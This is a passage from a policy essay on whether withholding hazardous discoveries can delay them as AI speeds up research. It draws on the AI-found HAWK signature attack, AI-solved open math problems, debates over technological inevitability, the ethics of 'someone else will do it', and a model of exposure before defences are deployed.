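If every AI developer doubled its pace, a rival four months behind the leader could catch up in two, so the leader would delay progress by only two months if it stopped alone. If only the leader sped up, its lead would grow and stopping would cause a longer delay. The first company to automate much of its AI research may therefore be able to cause a longer delay than any company can today, at least until others do the same.

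Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is restraint in publication, though Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to help its competitors.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method of making digital signatures, which show that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

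The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the mathematical structures that HAWK uses. Most of the human help was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

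Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. One AI agent working on the problem considered the crucial idea but rejected it too soon, and a second agent made it work. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only more thorough use of well-known tools.

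The preconditions had therefore existed for some time, and qualified people had been looking. An expert who found this weakness in 2024 and kept it secret might reasonably have expected it to stay secret for years. By the summer of 2026, a non-specialist with the right model could find it in a few days. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledged the flaw, and according to PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published.

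Allport's objection to lists of successes applies here too. Anthropic called the HAWK result and an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, the strongest it had found so far, but it did not count the ciphers on which its models made no progress. The HAWK result shows that AI can sharply raise the chance of a particular discovery, but one case can't show how often it does.

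### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. A full year at that pace would produce 64, sixteen times the earlier single-year record of four, but the pace can't last long because the list has at most 68 open problems left.

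Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results weren't mainly lucky counterexamples.

Attempts to solve open math problems have also become cheap. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results it published in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per success. That is less than a month's pay for many mathematicians, and some of these problems had been open for decades.

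These were first solutions, not rediscoveries. But the same rate applies when someone withholds a solution, because everyone else is still trying to find what they think is the first one. The figures are less useful for unexpected discoveries, and hazardous discoveries often lack the precise question that comes with a famous open problem.

### Different systems and the same result

The closest thing to an experiment on withheld results began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, ten research questions that they had already answered, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried the questions with AI systems. OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and most of the experts Google consulted accepted six of its system's proofs.

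Three questions were on both lists, and the lists together covered eight of the ten. Outsiders reproduced most of a small set of secret results within days, and two systems independently reproduced some of the same ones. If the systems' successes were unrelated, the expected overlap would also be three, but ten questions are far too few to show that they were unrelated. The mathematicians had given both companies a lot of help by publishing the exact questions and saying that answers existed.

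Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports another case from 2026, in which a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system each obtained a proof by using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways. Historians may argue about whether that makes two discoverers or one. The answer matters little for restraint, because one team's silence would not have stopped the other.

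Other candidates are less clear. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports a dispute over credit in which OpenAI denied any ties to other research.

In October OpenAI published a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with internal Claude models. Alpöge could have read OpenAI's result first, so the two don't count as an independent multiple, even if he didn't use it.

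Clean examples may be scarce partly because AI companies announce their results so quickly that rivals drop the problem.

### Why AI raises the rediscovery rate

AI increases both the number of groups searching and each group's yearly chance of success, which together determine the wait in the waiting-time model. HAWK shows the effect of a more capable searcher. Cheaper attempts also lead people to try problems they would never have spent a year on. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI as saying in August that finding solutions to ten long-standing problems had taken about $2,000 of computing in total.

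At $200 a problem, people can afford to try nearly all of them. The rediscovery rate may therefore rise most for obscure results, which used to be rediscovered rarely because hardly anyone was interested in them.

When many people use the same model, an improvement to it raises all their chances of making a discovery at once. A result beyond the reach of every public model may stay secret for years, then become available to thousands of people on the day a better model is released. If a company makes a hazardous discovery with an unreleased model, outsiders may be able to repeat it within months, when they get a model of similar ability. But a thousand users of the same model aren't a thousand independent searchers, since a mistake in the model can mislead all of them.

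News that a result exists can be enough to start a search. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, it gave up because it considered the task impossible. A researcher then wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and need a good deal of prompting. Claude later found an improved attack. News of a successful attack would have given the same encouragement to everyone with access to such a model.

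Terence Tao (2026) saw something similar in mathematics. He wrote in September that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, and he worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions. Published methods also spread quickly. A week after OpenAI disproved a geometric conjecture in May, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. For a hazardous discovery, announcing the result while withholding the method, as OpenAI did with o1, may therefore gain even less time than it did in 2024.

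### Restraint by a few providers

Dependence on a few AI companies could make restraint easier in one respect. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues had to persuade dozens of laboratories. If most people who might look for a certain weapon need one of three or four companies' models, those companies can stop many of them at once by refusing to help. They can also monitor requests and close accounts.

Open-weight models limit how long a pact among the closed companies would work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't make it refuse. The pact would probably hold back hacking abilities for about as long as the open models trail the closed ones,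 roughly half a year. It could last longer if the developers of the best open-weight models joined, and there are few of those too.

Refusals also depend on someone recognising the danger, and the Berkeley physicists of 1940 failed to see it. An AI company may likewise miss the danger in a question that looks like ordinary chemistry.

### Discoveries that need a laboratory

AI should speed up rediscovery least where people have to make or measure something. The essay *Brute intelligence* contrasts problems that a computer can solve in a closed box with discoveries that need people "poking at some metal or staring into outer space". If a project takes two years and a fifth of that is thinking, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would save less than five months. It could save more by choosing better experiments, but cells would still need time to grow, and a nuclear programme would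 still need factories.

Checking a result can be slow too. Anyone could confirm the HAWK attack in a few hours by running it against a weakened version of HAWK. The attack on AES was too large to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A new pathogen would be even harder to check, because somebody would have to make it and then test it on animals. For now, withholding a dangerous finding in biology probably causes a longer delay than withholding a cryptographic attack.

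## From "someone will find it" to "restraint is pointless"

The fullest recent version of the case against restraint comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. Whatever anyone chooses, they write, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". Their argument has five steps:

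1. New technologies depend on earlier ones and usually appear soon after those are in place, often in several places at once.
2. Societies that had no contact with each other developed much the same technologies.
3. When a technology offers a quick and very large advantage that nothing else can match, attempts to stop it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that only helps them, so somebody will build it.
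5. Full automation will do far more good than harm, so people should speed it up.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Its authors make money if readers agree with them, which is a reason to check their examples but not to reject their conclusion. Their most detailed critic, Drago, has a similar interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building a rival kind of AI. His reply, *Technocalvinism*, is named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether to save them.

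### Simultaneous discovery and isolated societies

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. Barnett and colleagues use this case, the telephone and the jet engine to argue that multiple independent discoveries, or multiples, are common. Like Ogburn and Thomas, they chose their examples because they were multiples, and they quote Merton instead of giving a count. Systematic counts show much lower rates of multiples for most discoveries, though not for famous inventions.

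They also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That two-year wait is short, but OpenAI was spending heavily to build this kind of model.

Other inventions took much longer to appear. The magazine Asterisk describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Earlier hourglasses may have left no trace, and perhaps few people wanted one when they had water clocks. Still, an invention's prerequisites show only the earliest date it could appear.

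In 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies, although the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude from this comparison that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures but not on carts, that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas instead of harnessing them to carts, and that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state. These cases refute the claim that every society develops the same technologies, but not the weaker claim that many do.

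We also can't learn much about timing from the comparison with Spain. The Spanish brought steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. If the two societies were on the same path, the Aztecs were more than two thousand years behind in ironworking.

*Convergence* has better evidence that technologies appear in a similar order. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that people made independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia). Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Including the Americas lowered it to 0.85. Some of the agreement is unavoidable, since nobody can make an axe before learning to shape a blade. But pottery also came before metalwork everywhere, for no obvious reason.

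Troeng's list leaves out anything that only one or two of the three regions invented, so it can't show how often societies invented different things. A constant delay also doesn't lower the correlation, which would be perfect even if one region had made every innovation 3,000 years after another.

### Technologies that people tried to stop

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power is weak evidence that people can turn down a technology, because it was easy to restrict when coal, gas and dams could also produce electricity. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They add that Catholic monarchs censored printing but could not stop Protestantism, that Britain banned exports of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and that American controls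 on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

In these three cases, governments were trying to stop the spread of something that already existed, so the smugglers did not have to reinvent the machines. The examples are good evidence that it is hard to keep a finished product from people who want to copy it, but much weaker evidence about research that nobody has done.

Even nuclear weapons have spread less than the argument suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today only nine are known or believed to have them, and South Africa has dismantled the ones it built. Many other countries could build them but have chosen to rely on treaties and allies. Silk is an older example. Chinese producers kept the lucrative method from Europe until the sixth century, hundreds of years after Romans began buying the cloth.

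Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They reply that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. That is a fair reason not to assume the restraint is permanent, but it also means that people can leave a feasible technology alone for at least a generation when its rewards are slow. Barnett and colleagues also accept that people may be able to delay or regulate even technologies with large and quick rewards. They deny only that people can give them up entirely.

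Drago objects that the essay's claim narrows from technologies in general, which supposedly appear almost spontaneously once their preconditions exist, to only those with a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology nobody developed lacked a decisive advantage. As with preconditions, this is a problem only if they judge the advantage afterwards. The essay identifies full automation as such a technology in advance, but its historical examples were not chosen that way.

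He also argues that people can create substitutes. Solar and wind power were too expensive to compete with fossil fuels until governments subsidised them and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. Whether a technology is irreplaceable can therefore depend on earlier choices, which weakens the contrast between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. However, making renewable energy cheap took decades, and most countries kept burning coal and oil in the meantime.

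Other critics say the essay treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. Countries could get better at making agreements and checking that others keep them. But better institutions might take longer to build than the technology they are meant to control.

### Whether full automation is different

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces workers will beat AI that helps them in virtually every job. They compare a person with a vacuum cleaner, who can clean only one room at a time, to a thousand robots, which could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

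Drago thinks tools for workers might keep up, because many people would pay to stay employed and companies with many individual customers can improve their products quickly. But he relied partly on how badly AI agents performed in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. He also admits he can't guarantee his approach will work. His reply is a reason to doubt that full automation is certain, but not a reason to expect that it won't happen.

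The last step, from "inevitable" to "people should speed it up", doesn't depend on the others. If full automation would do more good than harm, that would be a reason to hurry even if it were optional, but inevitability would not be a reason to hurry something that would do more harm. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate from earlier in 2025 of a roughly one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, charity and government support instead. Someone could agree with all of this and still want full automation to come later, so that governments have time to arrange the support.

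### Bostrom's more cautious claim

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) proposes a weaker claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which parts of the box fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box eventually fills.

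Bostrom is talking about capabilities, such as flight, not any particular aircraft. He sets no date and leaves the order open. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time or not at all. Mechanize's claim that the same technologies would appear in the same order is much stronger.

He gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but too difficult for anyone to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove it impossible would assume the conclusion.

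Bostrom expects such restraint to fail because a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. Mirror bacteria could become an example if biologists learn to build ordinary cells from scratch. But somebody still has to make that effort, and hardly anybody may want the technology, even if it is easy to develop.

Continued development is not guaranteed either. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, the war could have stopped most research for a very long time. Critics of Mechanize cite Petrov to show that one person can change the course of history. His decision shows how development might stop, though it is no evidence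 that humanity can give up a particular technology. A sufficiently destructive discovery could also end development, and anything still undiscovered might then remain so.

### What inevitability leaves open

Even if people are certain to develop both a weapon and a defence against it, it matters which comes first. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for cyberattacks must come before tools for stopping them. He is often right, but defenders may need to understand an attack before they can stop it. IBM's engineers could strengthen the DES cipher against differential cryptanalysis because they already knew how the attack worked. A group that wants the defence to come first may therefore have to make the dangerous discovery itself and keep it secret.

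The form of an invention is less predictable than the general idea. *Convergence* reports the inventor Danny Hillis's rough estimate of how many people reach each stage between an idea and a product. Perhaps 10,000 people think of using electricity for lighting, 1,000 imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, 100 work out the details, ten build a bulb that works, and one gets the world to adopt it. Kelly concludes that somebody was 100% likely to succeed.

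Hillis's numbers don't support this. If each of 10,000 people has an independent one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 37% chance that nobody does, as with the apples on Price's tree. Hillis was describing inventions that did succeed. His picture is more useful for deciding when to attempt restraint, since ten groups with working devices can agree more easily than 10,000 people with an idea. But by then the devices exist and somebody could copy them.

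The form an invention takes can also change its effects. Chinese printers had movable type by the eleventh century, about four hundred years before Gutenberg. But they needed thousands of different characters, and carving a whole page in wood was often cheaper. Gutenberg needed far fewer pieces of type, and printing with movable type spread across Europe within decades.

Philosophers disagree about whether the content of science, too, could have been different. In 2000 Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would reach the same results. *Inevitabilists* say yes, while *contingentists* think a different science might have been just as successful. Some contingentists point to David Bohm's 1952 version of quantum mechanics, which gives particles definite positions at all times but predicts the same results as the standard theory in ordinary laboratory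 experiments. They think it could have become the standard theory if physicists had taken it up earlier. The philosopher Léna Soler has examined why the dispute is so hard to settle. Nobody has a second science to compare with ours, and people disagree about what would count as equally successful.

This matters less for restraint than it might seem, because two theories that predict the same explosion are equally dangerous. But Hacking asks only about cases where somebody investigates the subject. So an inevitabilist can believe that every successful study of uranium would have found fission and still think that physicists could have studied something else.

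### "If I don't, someone else will"

A scientist offered work on chemical weapons may agree that nobody should do it, but point out that somebody else will take the job. The philosopher Glover (2003) takes this excuse seriously in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of a 1975 paper. He notes that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could use it too, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

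Glover first separates actions that make no difference from those that make a small one. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every villager instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but all 100 villagers still go hungry. Glover answers that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice.

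Delay is also a matter of degree. In the waiting-time model with five equal groups, the first group to abstain added only six months to the wait, but four groups abstaining together added eight years. If the first group decides its six months don't count, it is reasoning like the bandits.

Sometimes a refusal makes no difference. If ten equally good chemists apply for one job developing a weapon, it may be ready on the same day whoever is hired. How often this happens depends on how scarce the skills are. Companies don't pay huge sums for people they can easily replace, and Drago says that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to raise the offer by half.

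Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks the common objection "What if everyone did that?" fails when a replacement is certain. A full description of the act must include that somebody equally qualified would otherwise do it. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the results would be the same as if they had all refused and their replacements had taken it.

Glover has more hope for the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, which the replacement might not have done. The refusal may influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such weapons without seeming hypocritical. It can also start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each refusal makes the next more likely.

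The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. His departure had no obvious effect on when the American bomb was ready. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. He might have worked on arms control even if he had stayed on the project, but having left probably made him more convincing.

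Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do little good by refusing. In such cases he would accept the excuse rather than follow what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks following that principle can mean keeping one's own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He adds that it may sometimes be best not to publicise that the excuse is valid. The worry, according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is that people would use bad versions of the argument to justify all kinds of terrible behaviour.

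Others deny that responsibility depends on making a difference. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither shooter changed whether the victim died, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody was responsible. By the same reasoning, a scientist who builds a weapon is responsible for building it even if a replacement was waiting. This seems right about blame, but it doesn't make refusing any more effective, and someone choosing a policy needs to know what refusal would achieve.

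A stronger excuse is that the replacement would be worse. If a careful scientist would run a safer laboratory than the next applicant, refusing would do harm. But every group can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all join a race for that reason, most of them must be wrong.

### When every group reasons this way

"Someone else will do it" is a prediction about other people, and they may be making the same prediction. Suppose two groups must each decide whether to develop a dangerous technology, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives two sets of made-up values that one group might place on the possible outcomes.

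| Outcome for the group | Value with a small prize | Value with a large prize |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups stop | 3 | 3 |
| It continues alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both groups continue | 1 | 1 |
| It stops alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the other group stops. Stopping is then worth 3p on average. With the small prize, continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so stopping is better whenever p is above one half. If each group thinks the other will probably stop, both stop, and if each thinks the other will probably continue, both continue. With the large prize, continuing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. That is always more than 3p, so both groups continue whatever they expect the other to do, unless somebody can enforce an agreement.

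Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief has this effect on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or surpass people at many tasks. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. They trace the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it against the behaviour of companies or governments.

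The American atomic bomb is some evidence for this. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build one feared that Germany would get there first. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war, but the Americans didn't know this and kept building. Their fear of a rival helped produce the weapon even though the rival was far behind. After Germany surrendered, they had other reasons to finish it.

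Inventors may respond in the same way. *Convergence* says every inventor Kelly has known hurries to patent or release an idea before someone else does. If so, the belief that discoveries are usually multiples makes discoveries arrive sooner and closer together, and later historians will take the close dates as evidence for the belief.

Profit, as well as belief, can drive a race. A company might build a profitable AI system even if it were sure that nobody else would. Expecting AGI can also make people more cautious. Fisher and Severini begin with a 2023 statement in which Hinton and many others who took AGI seriously warned that AI could cause human extinction. The harmful belief is the narrower one that others will build the technology whatever one does. When an essay persuades engineers of this and its authors then hire them, the belief becomes a little more accurate.

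### An argument about cost

Drago says people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it, and points out that Marx and Calvin both campaigned for things they said were bound to happen. This objection isn't quite fair to Barnett and colleagues, who say the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. A person can sensibly work to make something happen sooner, even if it would have happened anyway.

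But they can do so only if the date matters. The essay's main reason for hurrying is that automation could bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives. If those cures came ten years later, many people would die who could have lived. Likewise, if a new weapon came ten years later, the people it would have killed in those years might live. The essay's case against delaying AI is therefore that delay would be harmful, which someone could argue without believing that anything is inevitable.

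*Convergence* cites Walter Isaacson, Einstein's biographer, as saying that somebody else would have found relativity, but not for at least ten years. Kelly uses this example to show how little genius matters, treating ten years as a small lead over the inevitable. That may be true for the history of physics, but delaying a hazardous discovery by ten years is pointless only if the delay would make nobody safer.

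## What a delay is worth when AI speeds up research

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than people otherwise would have. A mathematician who proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved a year later gives the world that theorem one year earlier. The extra year may be worth a great deal if people are waiting to use the theorem, and very little otherwise.

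The same reasoning applies to harm. A scientist who publishes a hazardous discovery five years before anyone else would have made it adds five years of danger, which holding back would avoid. How much good that delay does depends mainly on whether anybody has a defence ready by the time someone else makes the discovery.

### Exposure

*Exposure* is the time during which a hazardous discovery is in use or available and no adequate defence is in place. Delay can help by shortening this period, changing who makes the discovery first, or leaving them better prepared when they make it. A delay that does none of these moves the same danger to a later date. If no defence will ever exist, any delay still spares the people alive in the meantime some years of danger.

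Suppose researchers will discover a hazard in month 12, and others began working on a defence in month 0. The defence needs 18 months of research and then 18 months of deployment, which might mean running trials, building factories and installing equipment. It is ready in month 36, 24 months after the hazard is discovered, so exposure lasts 24 months.

Now suppose AI makes all research four times faster but doesn't speed up deployment. The hazard arrives in month 3. Research on the defence takes 4.5 months and deployment still takes 18, so the defence is ready in month 22.5. Exposure lasts 19.5 months, which is less than a fifth shorter than at the original research speed.

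In general, if the hazard takes H months of research, the defence takes R months of research and D months of deployment, and AI multiplies the speed of research by s, exposure is D + (R − H)/s, or zero if that is negative. As s grows, exposure approaches D, the deployment time. Faster research can therefore lengthen exposure as well as shorten it. If the hazard needs 30 months of research instead of 12, exposure is 6 months at the old speed and 15 months at the new one, because the defenders lose most of the head start they were using for deployment.

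| Situation | Hazard found | Defence ready | Exposure | Exposure if the hazard comes six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Research four times faster | Month 3 | Month 22.5 | 19.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Harder hazard, old speed | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 months | None |
| Harder hazard, research four times faster | Month 7.5 | Month 22.5 | 15 months | 9 months |
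| Defence needs only research, old speed | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Defence needs only research, four times faster | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months | None |

In the original example, a six-month delay removes six months of exposure at either speed, but it is much harder to maintain when research is four times as fast. The discovery then takes three months instead of twelve, so people have to postpone it from month 3 to month 9, and in those six months everyone else can do what used to be two years of research.

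Faster research also makes a secret less likely to last six months. If independent rediscovery takes two years on average at the old speed, the chance is 78%. It falls to 37% when research is four times faster. Abstaining from the search adds less delay too. In the earlier example of five equal groups and a two-year wait, one group could add six months by abstaining. At four times the speed, two groups abstaining would add only four months, so three would have to abstain to add at least six.

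The last two rows of the table describe a defence that needs no deployment, such as a software fix that installs itself. AI speeds up all of the defenders' work, so each month of delay lets them do what used to take four. A six-month delay is enough to end the exposure, whereas at the old speed it would have left 18 months of exposure. Short delays may therefore be worth much more for a software flaw than for a virus.

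Covid-19 vaccines show that a defence can take much longer to deploy than to design. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, after eleven months spent mostly on testing and manufacturing. Decades of earlier research made the quick design possible, but even an instantaneous design would have brought the vaccine forward by only two days.

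In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They ask readers to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. About eight months would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. Governments would have those eight months to understand the weapon, decide who should control it and negotiate with their rivals, and their officials would not think or travel any faster than before.

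MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply to people who hope to leave such problems to future AI systems. They argue that some decisions will come before AI is good enough to help with them, and that some preparations take too long to put off until then. The slow parts of a defence are an example.

Nobody knows how large the speed-up will be. In March, Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI was making AI research much easier but would not set off a runaway acceleration. The example does not depend on such an acceleration, since exposure lasts 21 months if research only doubles in speed and 18 months if it becomes instantaneous. Most of the danger in the example comes from deployment, which takes 18 months in every case.

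The example depends on defenders starting before the hazard exists. If they start only when they hear about it, a delay postpones the hazard and the defence equally, and exposure stays the same. Restraint can also stop the defenders by accident. For example, a general halt to AI research would slow the defence as much as the hazard if both sides relied on AI. A group that never looks for a hazard also can't help defenders prepare for it in the way IBM did with DES.

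### Choosing what to slow down

In 2002 Bostrom proposed that people try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this *differential technological development*. It is compatible with his later conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability, because it concerns only the order in which they do so.

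Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea in 2022. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another. A safety technology, such as the weakened bacteria that biologists adopted after Asilomar, makes the risky one less dangerous. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from it. A substitute provides the same benefits with less risk. For instance, making mirror molecules by ordinary chemistry would give drug companies less reason to want mirror bacteria.

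This kind of restraint sacrifices less than slowing down science as a whole, but somebody has to decide which research to restrain. Some virologists search for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic, so that others can prepare vaccines against them. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks this research does more to help attackers. In testimony to a US House subcommittee (Esvelt, 2021), he said that a would-be attacker needs to know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic and to obtain an infectious sample. As far as he knew, nobody yet had both. He expected thousands of people to have both in the near future if scientists identified such viruses, because many laboratories can now build a virus from its published genome.

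The next year, *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) set out a plan that combines delay with a defence. To delay the danger, Esvelt wants governments to agree not to test which viruses could cause pandemics, and companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. To detect an attack, laboratories would sequence the genetic material in sewage and other samples and look for anything spreading exponentially. The defence would be mainly physical, including ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in occupied rooms and protective equipment good enough to keep essential workers from catching any airborne virus.

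Esvelt does not rely on vaccines because they would probably arrive too late. He told 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus infected half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing. The most ambitious current programmes hope to get a new vaccine approved in 100 days, and a terrorist could make a virus spread faster than omicron by releasing it in several airports. Masks and lamps work against viruses that nobody has seen before, so a delay gives people time to make and install them before any hazardous discovery.

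The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, applies similar reasoning to AI. Some people in AI safety argue that governments must keep advanced models out of most people's hands, because the models will make it easy to hack infrastructure or build biological weapons and enough people would want to do so. Toner replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that restricting access in this way would become steadily harder and more authoritarian. The first company to reach a capability may need enormous resources, but the cost of matching it soon falls.

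Toner suggests using the interval to prepare instead. In *Helen Toner* (Cognitive Revolution), she describes *adaptation buffers* as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and widespread access to it, when people already know what is coming. The idea builds on work such as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which presents adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do or who can use them.

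Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about half a year in hacking ability. That buffer may be long enough for software companies to use the leading models to find and fix many of their worst flaws before attackers have equally good models. It is too short for an 18-month deployment, unless the deployment began about a year before the first demonstration. So a buffer is most useful to people who can act within weeks, and a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update may gain nothing from it.

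### What a delay costs

A delay can also postpone benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that much better AI might help cure. If AI were going to prevent nearly all of these deaths, each month's delay would mean about five million more deaths. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

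Few kinds of restraint would lead to anything close to five million deaths a month. For example, nobody is waiting for a cure that only mirror bacteria could provide. Slowing down AI in general would lead to many more deaths, but how many depends on what limits medical progress. Bostrom himself expects AI to take a while to reduce death rates, since new treatments need long clinical trials. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a month without new ones may delay treatment by much less than a month.

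A delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that the technology might have reduced. Better AI could help stop a pandemic or protect people from existing AI models. The attack on HAWK is a small example. It came before anyone had deployed HAWK, so the designers could withdraw it. If the attack had come five years later, banks and governments might have been relying on HAWK's signatures.

A pause can make the next step more dangerous, too. If companies stop training larger models but continue to buy chips and improve their methods, they will have a lot of unused capacity when the pause ends, which researchers call an *overhang*. If the computing power they can afford doubles every year, then after a two-year pause they could train a model with four times as much, without having learned anything from the models in between. A pause that leaves a large overhang may shorten exposure at first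 and then bring several hazards at once.

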